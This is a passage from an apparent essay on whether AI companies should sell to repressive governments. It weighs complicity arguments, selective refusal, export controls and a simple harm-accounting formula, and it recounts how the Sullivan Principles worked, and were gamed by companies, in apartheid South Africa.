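By the same formula, a company bears no blame for what it was wholly forced to do. But a company that opens an office in a country knowing that the police can demand its users' data has already made a free choice, so being forced later to hand over the data excuses it less.

Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to wrongdoing is wrong in itself, but may still be the right thing to do if there is no other way to achieve a greater good. They draw on emergency medicine in conflict zones, where an aid group may have to supply a warlord to reach patients. An AI company could use this defence for a hospital system that also gives the state some useful data. It would have to show that patients benefit enough, and that it could not have built the system without giving the state that data.

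### "If we do not sell, someone else will"

In 2014, Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at peaceful pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called the gas's origin "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument, which holds that a sale can be permissible if the victims would have been no better off without it.

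The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the same defence of British arms sales to South Africa, that someone else would sell the arms anyway, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He noted that it would also excuse a hired killer or the chief torturer in the South African police, since somebody will always take those jobs. Most people would not accept the excuse from a torturer, yet anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it hard to say what is wrong with it.

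Glover begins with a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers all go hungry again, but each bandit claims to have harmed nobody because no villager would notice one missing bean. Glover answers that each bandit did a hundredth of the harm to every villager. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that each bandit's share still adds up to a whole lunch. By this reasoning, an AI company that is one of ten suppliers to a surveillance programme cannot excuse itself by saying that it supplied only a tenth.

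A company that says a rival would take its place has a better excuse than the bandit. A bandit who stays at home leaves more beans in the bowls, but the police may end up with exactly the same system if a supplier refuses. Suppose a ministry wants software that would identify 1,000 government critics a month. One company refuses, and a rival gets the contract.

- If the rival delivers an equally good system on the same day at the same price, the refusal spares nobody.
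- If it delivers six months later, the ministry goes without 6,000 identifications in the meantime.
- If its system misses a fifth of the critics, 200 people a month escape notice.
- If the ministry would have bought both systems, the rival is not a replacement at all, and the first company's sale would have added to the harm.

Christensen also points out that an extra seller can push prices down, letting a regime buy more weapons than it could otherwise afford. Direct harm stops being a reason to refuse a sale only if the replacement would be as good, as quick and as cheap. In China, replacements for advanced chips fall far short of that if Amodei is right about the country's lag in production, but software built on an open-weight model may come close.

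The company also has to decide before it knows what its rivals will do. Christensen describes an exporter who sells weapons although the evidence suggests that no one else is offering them on similar terms. It later turns out that someone else was, so the sale made no difference, but the exporter was still wrong to make it given the evidence at the time.

Glover rejects the popular reply, "What if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a fair version of the question must include the fact that others will supply the product anyway. The answer is then the same as if we had asked what difference one sale makes.

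Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses on principle to work on chemical weapons may influence colleagues, can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite, and may find something more useful to do. Refusals can also build on one another in what Glover calls a spiral, as when each extra vote for a small party encourages more people to support it. He admits that side effects will not always decide the matter, since an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers may influence nobody by refusing. A leading AI company has a much weaker excuse, because governments and competitors notice what it does.

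Sometimes a company's refusal to supply political policing would change nothing, because a rival is ready to supply it instead. Glover discusses a principle that he takes from the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn: a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. Applied to AI, this principle would require the company to refuse anyway. Glover is sceptical of it, arguing that keeping one's own hands clean can be self-indulgent if other people suffer as a result.

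Philosophers of complicity disagree over how much it matters that someone else would have given the same help. Gardner holds that accomplices make a difference to the world through the people they help. Someone who accepts that might excuse a supplier whose help changed nothing. Katz, writing about consumers, argues that a purchase can contribute causally to a harm that would have happened anyway. On this view, the software the police used helped them find their victims, even if other software was available. That seems the better description of what happened, but it establishes only that the company contributed, and whether contributing was wrong still has to be argued.

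Christensen considers the philosopher Victor Tadros's example of a soldier who is about to kill a villager and offers a traveller some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager will die either way, yet Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for the traveller to accept. Christensen notes that the traveller has to kill to get the jellybeans, whereas an arms dealer would keep the money even if rebels destroyed the weapons on delivery. But both profit from someone else's helplessness. Christensen says a funeral director also earns a living from death, but does so by easing the suffering it causes. A company that sells surveillance tools to a secret police force makes the victims' position worse or, at best, no better.

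Christensen's own main reply is that a sale can also do "expressed harm", meaning harm expressed through the act of selling. A second supplier's gas replaces the first's, but each sale adds its own expressed harm. This answers defenders who argue from the sale's consequences, because the expressed harm of this sale would not have resulted from a rival's sale anyway. How much this matters in practice depends partly on whether victims and governments notice who sells.

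### What leaving costs, and who pays

Critics of withdrawal usually say it makes the company look principled while the people it claims to support lose jobs or services. Union Carbide told Multinational Monitor in 1985 that leaving South Africa would be "largely symbolic" and that staying would bring more equality. Tutu was skeptical of this concern for black workers, asking, "Since when have these companies been such altruists?"

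Several of the people Schmidt interviewed were prepared to accept the hardship withdrawal would cause. A union organiser in Port Elizabeth, whose members worked for American car companies, said they would give up their jobs if it helped the struggle. Police detained him under the Terrorism Act in June 1981. A church worker in Johannesburg denied that black people would suffer most. "When a ladder falls, the man on the highest rung is hurt most," he said, while those at the bottom get a few bruises.

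The ladder metaphor is a doubtful guide to economics, because losing a wage can ruin a poor family, while a rich one would hardly miss it. The organiser's answer is more persuasive because the organiser spoke for workers who could lose their jobs. It could not bind people who disagreed, but it weakened the companies' claim that they were staying for their workers' sake. AI companies seldom have such guidance. In the Emirates, for example, few people can openly ask a foreign company to stay or go. Exiles can speak more freely, but they will not lose the service themselves if a company withdraws from the country.

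Withdrawal also gives up any influence the company might have had later, which is a serious loss if the company has been using its influence. Schmidt replied that American companies had never used their influence to demand political rights for all South Africans or an end to the pass laws. A company with that record loses little leverage by leaving. If a company has already made a ministry change its plans, it has more to lose, and its critics have less reason to call for a complete exit.

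A company that leaves may keep some influence by announcing what would have to change before it returned. An AI company that has kept its models on its own servers could restore service quickly. Such an offer gives the government a reason to change only if it still wants the product and has not found a good replacement. A company that has sold its data centre to a local owner has much less to offer.

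## The case for refusing some customers and uses, and where the views part

A company in a repressive country can refuse to serve the police, intelligence agencies and censors while still serving schools, ordinary firms and the public. This policy of selective refusal suits people who agree with Tutu that companies should not supply tools of repression, but who doubt that a chatbot for schoolchildren is one.

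A company can refuse to sell to certain customers, such as a secret police force, or forbid certain uses of its software, such as tracking protesters. A rule against certain customers is easier to check before signing a contract, but it also blocks harmless work such as running a police pension scheme. A rule against certain uses allows that work, but the company then has to find out what the customer does after the sale.

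The two rules can lead to different decisions about the same contract. In 2018, critics asked Microsoft to stop all work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which was separating migrant children from their parents. According to Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018), the contract covered email, calendars, messaging and documents, and the agency was not using it for face recognition. The contract would therefore have been allowed under a rule against face recognition but not under a rule against working for the agency.

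Microsoft has since tried both approaches. VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software* reports three decisions that the company's president, Brad Smith, described in April 2019. Microsoft had refused to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House rated Not Free, because the system would have suppressed freedom of assembly. It had also refused a Californian police agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over, because the software made more mistakes with women and minorities. But it had sold the technology to an American prison, judging that the setting was limited and the system would make the prison safer.

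Microsoft judged each system by what it would do in its setting, which seems a better test than the country's rating. However, it did not name the customers it had turned down, so outsiders could not check its judgement. In June 2020 it adopted a simpler rule and joined Amazon and IBM in barring police from using its face recognition (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). Smith's pledge referred to police departments in the United States, which answer to elected officials, and did not mention police who answer to a dictator.

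Microsoft's broadest rule restricts use: "We do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians," Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a 2025 message to staff. He added that the company applied this principle in every country. Microsoft's terms of service include the ban for all customers. The company enforced it that year by cutting off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but it still sells the ministry other products, including language translation, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

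### When the refused customer gets the product anyway

The main objection to selective refusal is that general-purpose AI can easily pass from one customer or use to another. A network of face-recognition cameras has few purposes, so a company can tell what it is refusing. But translation software works as well on an intercepted phone call as on a tourist's question, and a model that sorts complaints for a telephone company could sort informers' reports for the police.

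Smith acknowledged in 2018 that a company can closely manage a complete service or the work of its own consultants, but has more trouble regulating customers who build face recognition on its general infrastructure. When Microsoft investigates misuse, it declines to open customers' files and relies on its own business records and on outside reports, which may arrive long after the harm.

A commercial customer can also acquire ties to security agencies. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* cites reporting that DarkMatter, a firm controlled by the Emirati state, took part in hacking and mass surveillance aimed at journalists and human rights activists. After a scandal in 2019 the firm dissolved, and G42, the country's leading AI company, reportedly absorbed much of it. G42's chairman is also the country's national security adviser. A supplier that refused DarkMatter but accepted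 G42 would have to find out which staff and projects had moved to G42.

Computing power is even easier to pass on, because a customer can use a chip remotely from another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best processors rented time on them abroad. An acceptable customer that owns a data centre may therefore rent its chips to companies the supplier should refuse.

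Selective refusal still has some use despite these examples. A police force that gets a model through a front company has to adapt it without the developer's engineers, and it may lose access when the developer notices. Refusal probably achieves most when the customer needs custom work and least when it needs only servers or an open-weight model. Microsoft now says it is strengthening the reviews it carries out before signing national security contracts. That is a sensible time to ask questions, because the customer still wants something from the company.

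### Leaving the line to elected governments

Some people think elected governments, rather than companies, should decide which customers and uses to rule out. Governments would do this through export controls, which require a licence to sell certain goods abroad, and sanctions, which forbid dealings with particular people, companies or countries. Companies would then sell whatever the law allows.

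Smith's 2018 post gives two arguments for this view, although he was writing about rules for face recognition in general rather than about exports. He thought it more sensible for an elected government to regulate companies than for unelected companies to regulate the government. He also argued that if one company changes its practices and its rivals do not, governments will buy from the rivals, whereas a law binds every company under its jurisdiction.

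The democratic argument against refusing customers is weaker for repressive markets than for American police. Microsoft's unelected executives restrict an agency that voters can control when they refuse a police department in California, but they override no voters there when they refuse a monarchy's security service. American voters can properly decide what American companies export, but the people those exports might harm have no vote in American elections.

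The practical argument holds despite this objection. Governments can draw the same distinctions between customers and uses that companies do. In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, proposed controls on sales to foreign police and security agencies in countries under an American arms embargo. BIS (2024) also proposed restricting face-recognition technology that could enable mass surveillance, citing the protection of human rights. The rule on police agencies would have covered China but not the Emirates, which are under no such embargo.

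American policy towards the Emirates shows that a government can obtain concessions that few companies could win on their own. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports that under American pressure G42 said it had sold its holdings in Chinese technology firms and removed Chinese equipment from its data centres. A G42 representative valued the equipment at between $1.7 billion and $2 billion, though much of it had already lost value. Bloomberg reported that the holdings went to an Abu Dhabi fund overseen by the same national security adviser as G42, so the separation from China may be less complete than it looks.

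Washington used this influence mainly to keep its technology away from China. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) lists the conditions observers expected in the licences for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia: no Chinese technology or personnel, records of use, and American rights of inspection. None of these conditions forbids a government from using the chips against its own critics. The records might reveal such use, but only if an inspector looked for it.

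The main objection to letting governments decide which customers and uses to refuse is that a company's home government may want the sale. In July 2026 the United States exempted Emirati government agencies and approved companies from needing licences for advanced AI chips. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42, Amazon and xAI among the approved companies. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) gives military and commercial reasons for the exemption, including help against Iran, trade, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

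Under certain conditions, the same rule lets Emirati government agencies receive items that the United States controls for "crime control", which include police equipment, without individual licences. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs noticed that government bodies also appear to qualify for controlled cybersecurity items, which the Commerce Department had not pointed out. A company that treated American law as its only limit would therefore have had fewer reasons to refuse an Emirati ministry in August than in June, although nothing in the rule suggests that the ministry had begun to treat critics better.

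The rule also provided for favourable review of licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a firm linked to President Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify. The investment gives people a reason to doubt that a government will always judge a sale more impartially than the seller, although it may not have influenced the rule.

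US policy on selling AI chips to China has changed several times. The administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It later relaxed its review of licences for the more powerful H200, a move the president said would "support American jobs" (JD Supra, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). Between December 2025 and May 2026, officials approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, though the records of these approvals do not confirm any deliveries (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*).

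In November 2026 the government tightened its rules again, this time on chips in third-party data centres abroad. The new rule also requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Each change may have been defensible as trade or security policy, but a company cannot learn much from them about whether a sale will help to jail dissidents.

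A moderate version of this view avoids the worst of the problem by treating the law as a minimum. The government bans the sales that no company should make, and each company can still refuse others. Smith himself wrote that the need for government leadership did not absolve companies of their own responsibilities.

### The disagreement as a sum

The positions differ partly over values, but also over quantities that they seldom state. The following accounting is an illustration, not a measurement. It uses five quantities:

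- *D* is the harm the product does if the company supplies it without conditions.
- *r* is the share of that harm that the company's conditions prevent.
- *s* is the share of that harm that rivals' products would do if the company left.
- *B* is the benefit that ordinary users lose if the company leaves.
- *L* is the harm that follows from the legitimacy the company's presence adds.

If the company stays, its conditions leave (1 − *r*)*D* of the original harm, and its presence adds *L*. If it leaves, rivals do *sD* of harm and users lose *B*. Staying does less harm when

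(1 − *r*)*D* + *L* < *sD* + *B*.

Dividing by *D* and rearranging gives

*r* + *s* + *B*/*D* > 1 + *L*/*D*.

Suppose that rivals would replace 70 percent of the harm (*s* = 0.7), that users' loss equals 15 percent of *D* (*B*/*D* = 0.15), and that the harm from legitimacy equals 10 percent of *D* (*L*/*D* = 0.1). If conditions prevent a fifth of the harm (*r* = 0.2), the left side is 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.15 = 1.05 and the right side is 1.10, so leaving is better. If they prevent three tenths (*r* = 0.3), the left side rises to 1.15 and staying is better. The answer changes at *r* = 0.25, and probably no one could measure the effect of a usage policy precisely enough to know which side of that figure a real contract is on.

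Selective refusal tries to prevent the harm while keeping the benefit. Suppose *D* is 100 units, all of it from security customers, and all the benefit goes to the public. If a company refuses the security customers but keeps serving the public, 70 units of harm remain from rivals and at most 10 from legitimacy, for a total of at most 80. Complete withdrawal would leave 85, because users would also lose their 15 units of benefit. But refusal prevents only 30 units of harm. If the police bring back a sixth of that by getting access through ordinary customers, the total rises to as much as 85, which could erase the advantage over leaving.

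Government controls can lower *s* because they can stop several suppliers at once. If they cut it from 0.7 to 0.5 in the same example, staying would be the better choice only if conditions prevented more than 45 percent of the harm. Controls that bind one country's companies but not their foreign competitors would lower *s* much less.

A government that can easily find another supplier has little reason to accept conditions, so a high *s* tends to go with a low *r*. A company with no serious rival can demand more if it stays, but it would also prevent more harm by leaving. Both sides can therefore make their strongest case about the same product. *s* can also be greater than 1 if the replacement is worse, as with the South African firm whose new owners dropped Sullivan's code.

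The sum measures lost benefits and the jailing of critics in the same units, although they usually affect different people. If enough users each gain slightly from a better search engine, their combined benefit could outweigh the imprisonment of a few people. Many people would reject that trade however large *B* became.

Complicity may also count against a sale regardless of how the harms add up. On Lepora and Goodin's view, a company that helps police find dissidents bears some responsibility even when *r* = 0.3 and staying does slightly less harm. A greater good could justify the company's part, but a margin of 0.05 on invented figures would hardly count as one.

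Each term still raises questions of fact:

- For *D*, what can the police do with the product that they could not do before?
- For *r*, do companies keep to their codes when doing so costs them business, and can they tell when a government breaks their terms?
- For *s*, how soon do rivals replace a company that leaves, and how good are their products?
- For *B*, what do users lose, and can they find it elsewhere?
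- For *L*, does a foreign company's presence make anyone think better of a repressive government, and does that help the government repress people?

The accounting leaves out that losing companies could weaken a government or push it to reform. If that happens often, the formula undervalues withdrawal.

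## Did the apartheid code change what companies did?

Sullivan's code ran in South Africa from 1977 to 1994, long enough for historians and economists to compare what companies promised with what they did. Companies that signed it desegregated canteens and washrooms, promoted some black staff and paid for classrooms and ambulances. They did much less about wages and trade unions, and the code never limited what they could sell to the government.

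### Drafting the code with the companies

When Sullivan first proposed a code in 1975, his fellow directors at General Motors objected that apartheid was South Africa's domestic affair and that an American company had no right to interfere. According to *Black Power, Inc* (Levy, 2018), which draws on Sullivan's papers, he then threatened to resign from the board. The company had appointed him partly to improve its reputation on race, and his departure would have damaged it badly. Its chairman agreed to support the code if Sullivan could persuade enough other companies to join.

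Frank Cary, the chairman of IBM, helped Sullivan find them. In early 1976 Sullivan met executives from some of the largest American companies in South Africa at an IBM training centre on Long Island, chosen to avoid reporters. Cary had already warned other executives that the city of Gary, Indiana, was imposing sanctions on companies with South African operations, and that members of Congress had introduced a sanctions bill. He thought companies might have to give up their business in South Africa if they did nothing to show that they disapproved of apartheid.

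While negotiating the text, the executives rejected Sullivan's proposal to make compliance with the code a condition of any new investment by a signatory in South Africa. They also insisted that the code stay private, with no government oversight, and that it require nothing against South African law. James Wilcock, the head of Joy Manufacturing, did not want to take part and wrote that he refused to keep "sticking my nose into the business of other countries".

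In June 1976, police opened fire on students protesting in Soweto, a black township outside Johannesburg. The shootings set off an uprising in South Africa and new calls abroad for sanctions. Support for the code grew quickly, and General Motors, Ford and IBM were among its first twelve signatories in March 1977.

### What the code required and what it left out

The first version of the code, soon known as the Sullivan Principles, had six rules. Signatories promised desegregation, fair treatment and equal pay. They also promised to train substantial numbers of black and other non-white staff for supervisory, administrative, clerical and technical jobs, and to appoint more of them as managers and supervisors. The sixth rule dealt with employees' lives outside work, covering housing, transport, schooling, recreation and health.

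A company could do all of this without challenging the laws that sustained apartheid. As Seidman points out, the code did not ask companies to ignore job reservation, which kept many skilled and better-paid jobs for white people, or to oppose the pass laws or the migrant labour system, which separated workers from their families. It also did not require them to recognise black trade unions, apparently because several important companies would not accept such a clause.

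Even the modest demands made some managers nervous. In April 1977, Union Carbide reported to Sullivan that it had removed the "whites-only" signs from the toilets at all its South African mines and factories. One sign remained, on a women's toilet at the head office in Johannesburg. "We are feeling our way with respect to this last sign," the company wrote, explaining that it shared the building with other tenants and had met resistance.

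*An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (Webb, 2023) compares Sullivan's 1979 additions to the code with the work of the Wiehahn Commission, a government inquiry into South African labour law. In May 1979 the commission recommended that the state recognise unions with black members, and the government put the proposals into effect over the next two years. About four months after the commission's first report, Sullivan asked signatories to support black workers' right to form or join unions, and to support changes in the law that would let migrant workers live with their families.

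On unions, the code followed the government. A committee of signatories claimed that many of the reforms before the commission had started with Sullivan's code, but it had an interest in saying so. South African employers also had their own reasons to want reform, since they were short of skilled workers and the law kept most of the population out of skilled jobs. In October 1977, months after Sullivan published his code, academics at the University of Natal reported that 181 of the 454 firms they surveyed were already prepared to accept black unions.

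The largest addition to the code came in 1984 and 1985, when it began to require companies to oppose apartheid publicly and work to end it. A company could no longer comply by treating its own workers well while staying silent about the government.

### How companies earned their grades

The signatories at first meant to keep their reports private and publish only a summary of the group's performance, which was no use to investors choosing between companies. In 1977 Harvard adopted a policy of "selective investment", under which it would keep shares only in companies that could show they were promoting reform in South Africa, and other universities did the same. The universities needed a way to tell which companies met this standard, and Sullivan's code was the only one they could find.

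Sullivan had asked Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm in Massachusetts, to compile the summary. Under pressure from investors, it began to grade each company:

1. Managers in South Africa filled in a questionnaire about their own company.
2. The company's local auditors confirmed some of the answers, such as the payroll figures. Arthur D. Little took most of the rest on trust and did no research of its own.
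3. Arthur D. Little gave the company a grade, without explaining how much each answer counted. The top grade meant that the company was making acceptable progress.
4. Universities, pension funds, cities and state legislatures used the published grades to decide which shares to hold.

The signatories paid for the grading through a joint body, the Industry Support Unit. Arthur D. Little, which graded the companies, received about $18,000 a month, and each report cost about $250,000. The firm therefore depended on the companies it graded for its fee, although it was willing to fail some of them. In 1980 it put Borg-Warner, a manufacturer that had not met the basic requirements, in its third category.

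A more serious weakness was that the monitors heard only from management. According to Seidman, they never asked unions, employee committees or recipients of company grants for their views. As far as anyone knows, they never checked whether companies respected workers' freedom to join a union. Their charts also did not make clear whether "black" meant only Africans or included people the government classed as coloured or Asian, although apartheid treated these groups very differently.

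In 1979, a council of ministers that had worked with Sullivan for years visited 24 signatories in South Africa, and according to Levy, its report strongly criticised the companies' self-monitoring. Companies, however, complained that the questionnaires were long and distracted them from their business.

Managers also learned to raise their company's grade by spending money. Many multinationals began to tie their South African managers' bonuses to the company's rating, so the managers had a personal reason to work out what the graders rewarded. Spending on local communities was the only part of the code for which Arthur D. Little relied entirely on verified figures, and it seemed to count heavily. Paying for a classroom was also quicker and easier than training and promoting black supervisors, which took years and often angered white staff.

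Seidman found that within five years managers had learned to get a good grade by spending money in black communities. By the mid-1980s companies were competing to pay for classrooms and ambulances, and paid less attention to desegregation and promotion. Some managers had doubts, and one argued against "adopting" a township school because many black employees objected to what the government allowed such schools to teach. But head offices wanted results. An executive at Reader's Digest in South Africa recalled that some senior officers wanted the top rating for moral reasons, "but all needed the highest rating for business reasons."

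Anyone who grades AI companies will face the same problem. It is easy to count grants to local universities and hours of staff training, but hard to find out how many people a police force has identified with a company's model. If the grade depends on what is easy to count, companies will spend their money on things like grants and training.

### What changed at work

The clearest progress was in desegregation. In Arthur D. Little's first report, in 1978, three quarters of the reporting companies said they had integrated their facilities, and 55 of 78 said they had common benefit plans for all races. These figures were self-reported. Better evidence comes from a sceptic, Terry Myers, who worked for the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a group of church investors who had doubted the code. Subsidiaries had once told him they could not desegregate some facilities because rebuilding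 would cost too much. After a visit in 1978, he wrote to Sullivan that companies had now spent substantial sums on desegregation.

A company could officially desegregate its workplace and still leave it divided by race. At a labour conference in 1980, the trade unionist Ray Denison explained that a company could replace a "Whites Only" sign with one reading "Senior Staff Only". If it promoted no black workers to senior posts, the same people would keep using the same rooms.

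Companies that signed the code were slow to promote Black, coloured and Asian workers. These groups held 3 percent of supervisory jobs at the signatories in 1977 and 16 percent in 1993, according to Seidman. Combining the three groups may also hide how little of the gain went to Black workers. Ford, for example, said it had increased its non-white salaried staff by 187 percent in three years, but an audit by the South African Institute of Race Relations found that of 165 new employees, 108 were coloured and 57 were Black. The code does not account for these groups' whole gain in supervisory jobs, since employers also needed more skilled workers and the government was relaxing job reservation.

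Mlungwana Mini, a black worker at General Motors, told Webb about applying for a better-paid job as what he called a patent-maker. The interviewers turned him down, saying such jobs were "for the English". He got his promotion in 1985, eight years after General Motors helped launch the code.

Seidman found no evidence that the signatories had narrowed the gap between average black and white pay. They could have obeyed the rule on equal pay without narrowing it. If a factory pays every labourer $200 a month and every supervisor $1,000, whatever their race, it gives equal pay for equal work. But if all the labourers are black and all the supervisors are white, its white employees earn five times as much as its black ones. The gap would close only if black workers moved into the better jobs, and most remained in unskilled work.

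The economists Bernasek and Porter (1997) tested these effects statistically in *Private Pressure for Social Change in South Africa*, using a sample of American signatories. They looked at the growth of non-white employment, wages, and promotion into supervisory and management jobs, and judged the code's impact "modest at best". This result is damaging because companies had explicitly promised to improve all three. The economy was partly to blame, since South Africa was in recession for much of the period and a company that is not hiring has few chances to change who works for it.

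According to Seidman's figures, the signatories also spent more than $15 million on health, education, training, community development and black-owned businesses between 1977 and June 1985. Some of this surely helped people, but nobody assessed what it achieved.

### How defenders and critics read the record

Prakash Sethi and Oliver Williams, two business ethicists who worked closely with Sullivan in the 1980s, take a generally favourable view of the code in their book *Economic Imperatives and Ethical Values in Global Business* (2000), but they think the monitoring weakened its credibility. Seidman reports that they think companies pressed Sullivan to rely on Arthur D. Little. One explanation they offer is that he accepted weak auditing because he expected to use publicity to "raise the goalposts" later.

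The history of the code gives this explanation some support. Companies that had refused any mention of unions in 1977 belonged to a scheme that endorsed unions by 1979 and required public opposition to apartheid by 1985. If Sullivan had insisted on all this at the first meeting, probably no company would have signed. But monitoring remained weak, so raising the requirements did not ensure that companies met them.

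Reid Weedon, who ran the grading, preferred to see "the cup [as] half full" and thought the direction of change mattered more than whether companies had met every goal. Some defenders go further and argue that the experience taught businesses to accept social responsibility. Seidman grants that some managers came to take it seriously, at least once their headquarters rewarded them for it. She also notes that in 1987 a General Motors spokesman published an essay calling it "imperative" that American companies stay in South Africa, just as the company was deciding to sell its subsidiary there.

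Critics on the left often accused Sullivan of selling out to business. Levy (2019), in *Black Power in the Boardroom*, rejects both that charge and the companies' own publicity, and describes a long negotiation between black and white executives under pressure from protesters. Sullivan himself was uncertain, and in May 1978 he wrote to a bishop in Cape Town to ask whether the code was having any effect: "It would be helpful to know if I am wasting my time." Two years later he told American businessmen in Johannesburg that any company should "pack up and get out" if it did not do its part.

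The workplace figures support Weedon on the direction of change, but they provide little evidence that the change was large. Critics are also right that such a code could not have ended apartheid by itself, and by 1985 Sullivan no longer claimed that it could.

### Workers who used the code as a weapon

Black workers had no part in writing or monitoring the code, but some of them used it. Webb interviewed former workers and union organisers, and her best example is a dispute at Colgate-Palmolive, one of the first signatories, which had the highest possible grade.

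The Chemical Workers' Industrial Union began to organise at Colgate in 1980, after workers complained that the company still had separate toilets and canteens. Colgate refused to meet the union's representatives, saying that it already paid well and did more for its workers than any union could. In December 1980 the organiser Chris Bonner wrote to Sullivan, arguing that a signatory should recognise the union. The workers also tried to enforce the code themselves. Dusty Ngwane, a shop steward, encouraged them to use the white changing room. When the foreman ordered them out, Ngwane told him that the Sullivan Principles gave them the right to wash there, "but of course we had to vacate."

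In May 1981 the union called a national boycott of Colgate's products and distributed more than 15,000 posters and stickers. Two thirds of those who voted backed a strike. Management gave in and signed a recognition agreement that August, after a sixteen-month dispute.

The boycott and the strike vote probably did more than the code to move Colgate. But the code gave the union a published promise to hold the company to, and a well-known American to complain to. Bonner remembered it as concrete and useful when unions had few such tools. Alec Erwin, another organiser, told Webb that before the 1979 reforms unregistered unions often chose to organise at foreign-owned factories, because unions abroad could pressure the parent company.

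The dispute also shows that a company could earn a top grade without recognizing a union that represented black workers. By 1982, nine American companies had signed recognition agreements with such unions, while 31 were in the top category, so at least 22 of the top-rated companies had no agreement. One signatory of the code stated in its report, "we do not believe unions to be necessary or desirable", and suffered no penalty. Borg-Warner received its failing grade in 1980, the same year it agreed to negotiate with a union, which went on to more than double the workers' minimum wage. The company had neglected other parts of the code, but its workers surely gained more from the higher wage than they would have from a new classroom.

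Sullivan supported black workers less dependably in public than in private. In November 1979, Ford dismissed more than 700 black workers after a strike at its assembly plant in Port Elizabeth. The American consul in Johannesburg remarked on Sullivan's "deafening silence". In January 1980, Sullivan wrote privately to Henry Ford II in support of the strikers, but by then Ford had negotiated with two black unions and begun to rehire. Xolile Mini, a former Ford worker, later told Sullivan that the union had forced the company to apply the code and deserved more of the credit.

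Colgate was not typical. Nelson Mthombeni, the president of a textile workers' union, said some companies used the code against unions by telling staff that an integrated canteen proved there was no discrimination. Many organisers never used the code. Seidman writes that when interviewers asked black unionists about the Sullivan Principles in the mid-1980s, the most common answer was "The what?" The code seems to have helped workers where a union was already strong enough to organise a boycott or a strike, but done little for them elsewhere.

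In most repressive markets, the people whom AI puts at risk cannot threaten to strike, as the Colgate workers did. A dissident under surveillance does not work for the company that supplies the software and may not know its name. Journalists and exiles could still quote the promises in a published code, but they would need to find out what the police were doing with the product.

### What companies remained free to sell

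The Sullivan Principles governed how companies treated their workers, not how customers used the companies' products. IBM was among the first to sign, and its chairman had recruited other companies to the code. Yet IBM could have sold a computer to the ministry that ran the pass system without breaking any of the six principles or lowering its grade. American companies dominated the South African computer market, so the code left unrestricted the use of some of the most useful products a government could buy.

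The government did not always let companies choose whether to sell to it. In March 1983 the church activist Timothy Smith warned Sullivan that South Africa had ordered Standard Oil of California to sell to its police and military, as Webb found in Sullivan's papers. A company that filled such an order would have supplied the forces that kept apartheid in place, but the code did not cover such sales, even after the later additions.

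People already knew about the problem, since Polaroid's workers had protested about its film in 1970. But Sullivan took his rules largely from American policy against racial discrimination, which dealt with companies as employers. The executives who bargained over the text also wanted to avoid a confrontation with the South African government, and a ban on sales to its police would certainly have caused one.

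For an AI company, the employment rules would be the least important part of a code. A firm that sells access to a model may have a few dozen staff in a country and millions of users, and it could treat every employee well while its largest customer used the model to sort dissidents. Nobody in South Africa tried a usage policy under the Sullivan code, so its record is weak evidence about whether one can work, though it is better evidence about how companies respond to monitoring and pressure.

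### What made companies comply

Sullivan began to succeed with companies when they faced pressure from sanctions campaigners and investors. The first twelve signed after the Soweto uprising had revived the campaign for sanctions. In October 1977 the presidents of the University of Minnesota, Columbia University and about fifty other institutions wrote to American companies urging them to adopt the code, and offered to use their influence as investors. A year later Sullivan told an official at Minnesota that the response before the letter had been "not too encouraging", but that 107 companies had now signed.

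Sullivan was writing to an ally and may have given too much credit. The counts are also unreliable. Levy gives 61 signatories for the end of 1978, while Seidman gives 78 companies reporting in 1977 and 112 signatories by 1985, out of about 250 American companies in South Africa. But it is clear enough that companies joined in large numbers only after big shareholders had started to ask who had signed.

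Students occupied university buildings and demanded that universities sell their shares in companies operating in South Africa, and several did. Michigan State University sold $7.2 million of such stock. A university that wanted to keep its shares could point to the Sullivan grades and say that it held only responsible companies. This made it believable that universities would sell shares in companies that refused to sign the code or got poor grades, since trustees could easily offer those sales as a concession to students.

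Share prices do not seem to explain why companies took the threat of divestment so seriously. Seidman notes that studies at the time found no serious effect on a company's stock when its grade changed. This fits the model of Broccardo and colleagues, in which divestment lowers share prices only slightly. Executives probably worried more about the bad publicity each announced sale brought, and saw divestment as a sign that worse could follow. Cities such as East Lansing, Michigan, were changing their purchasing as well as their investments, and Congress might pass a law limiting investment in South Africa.

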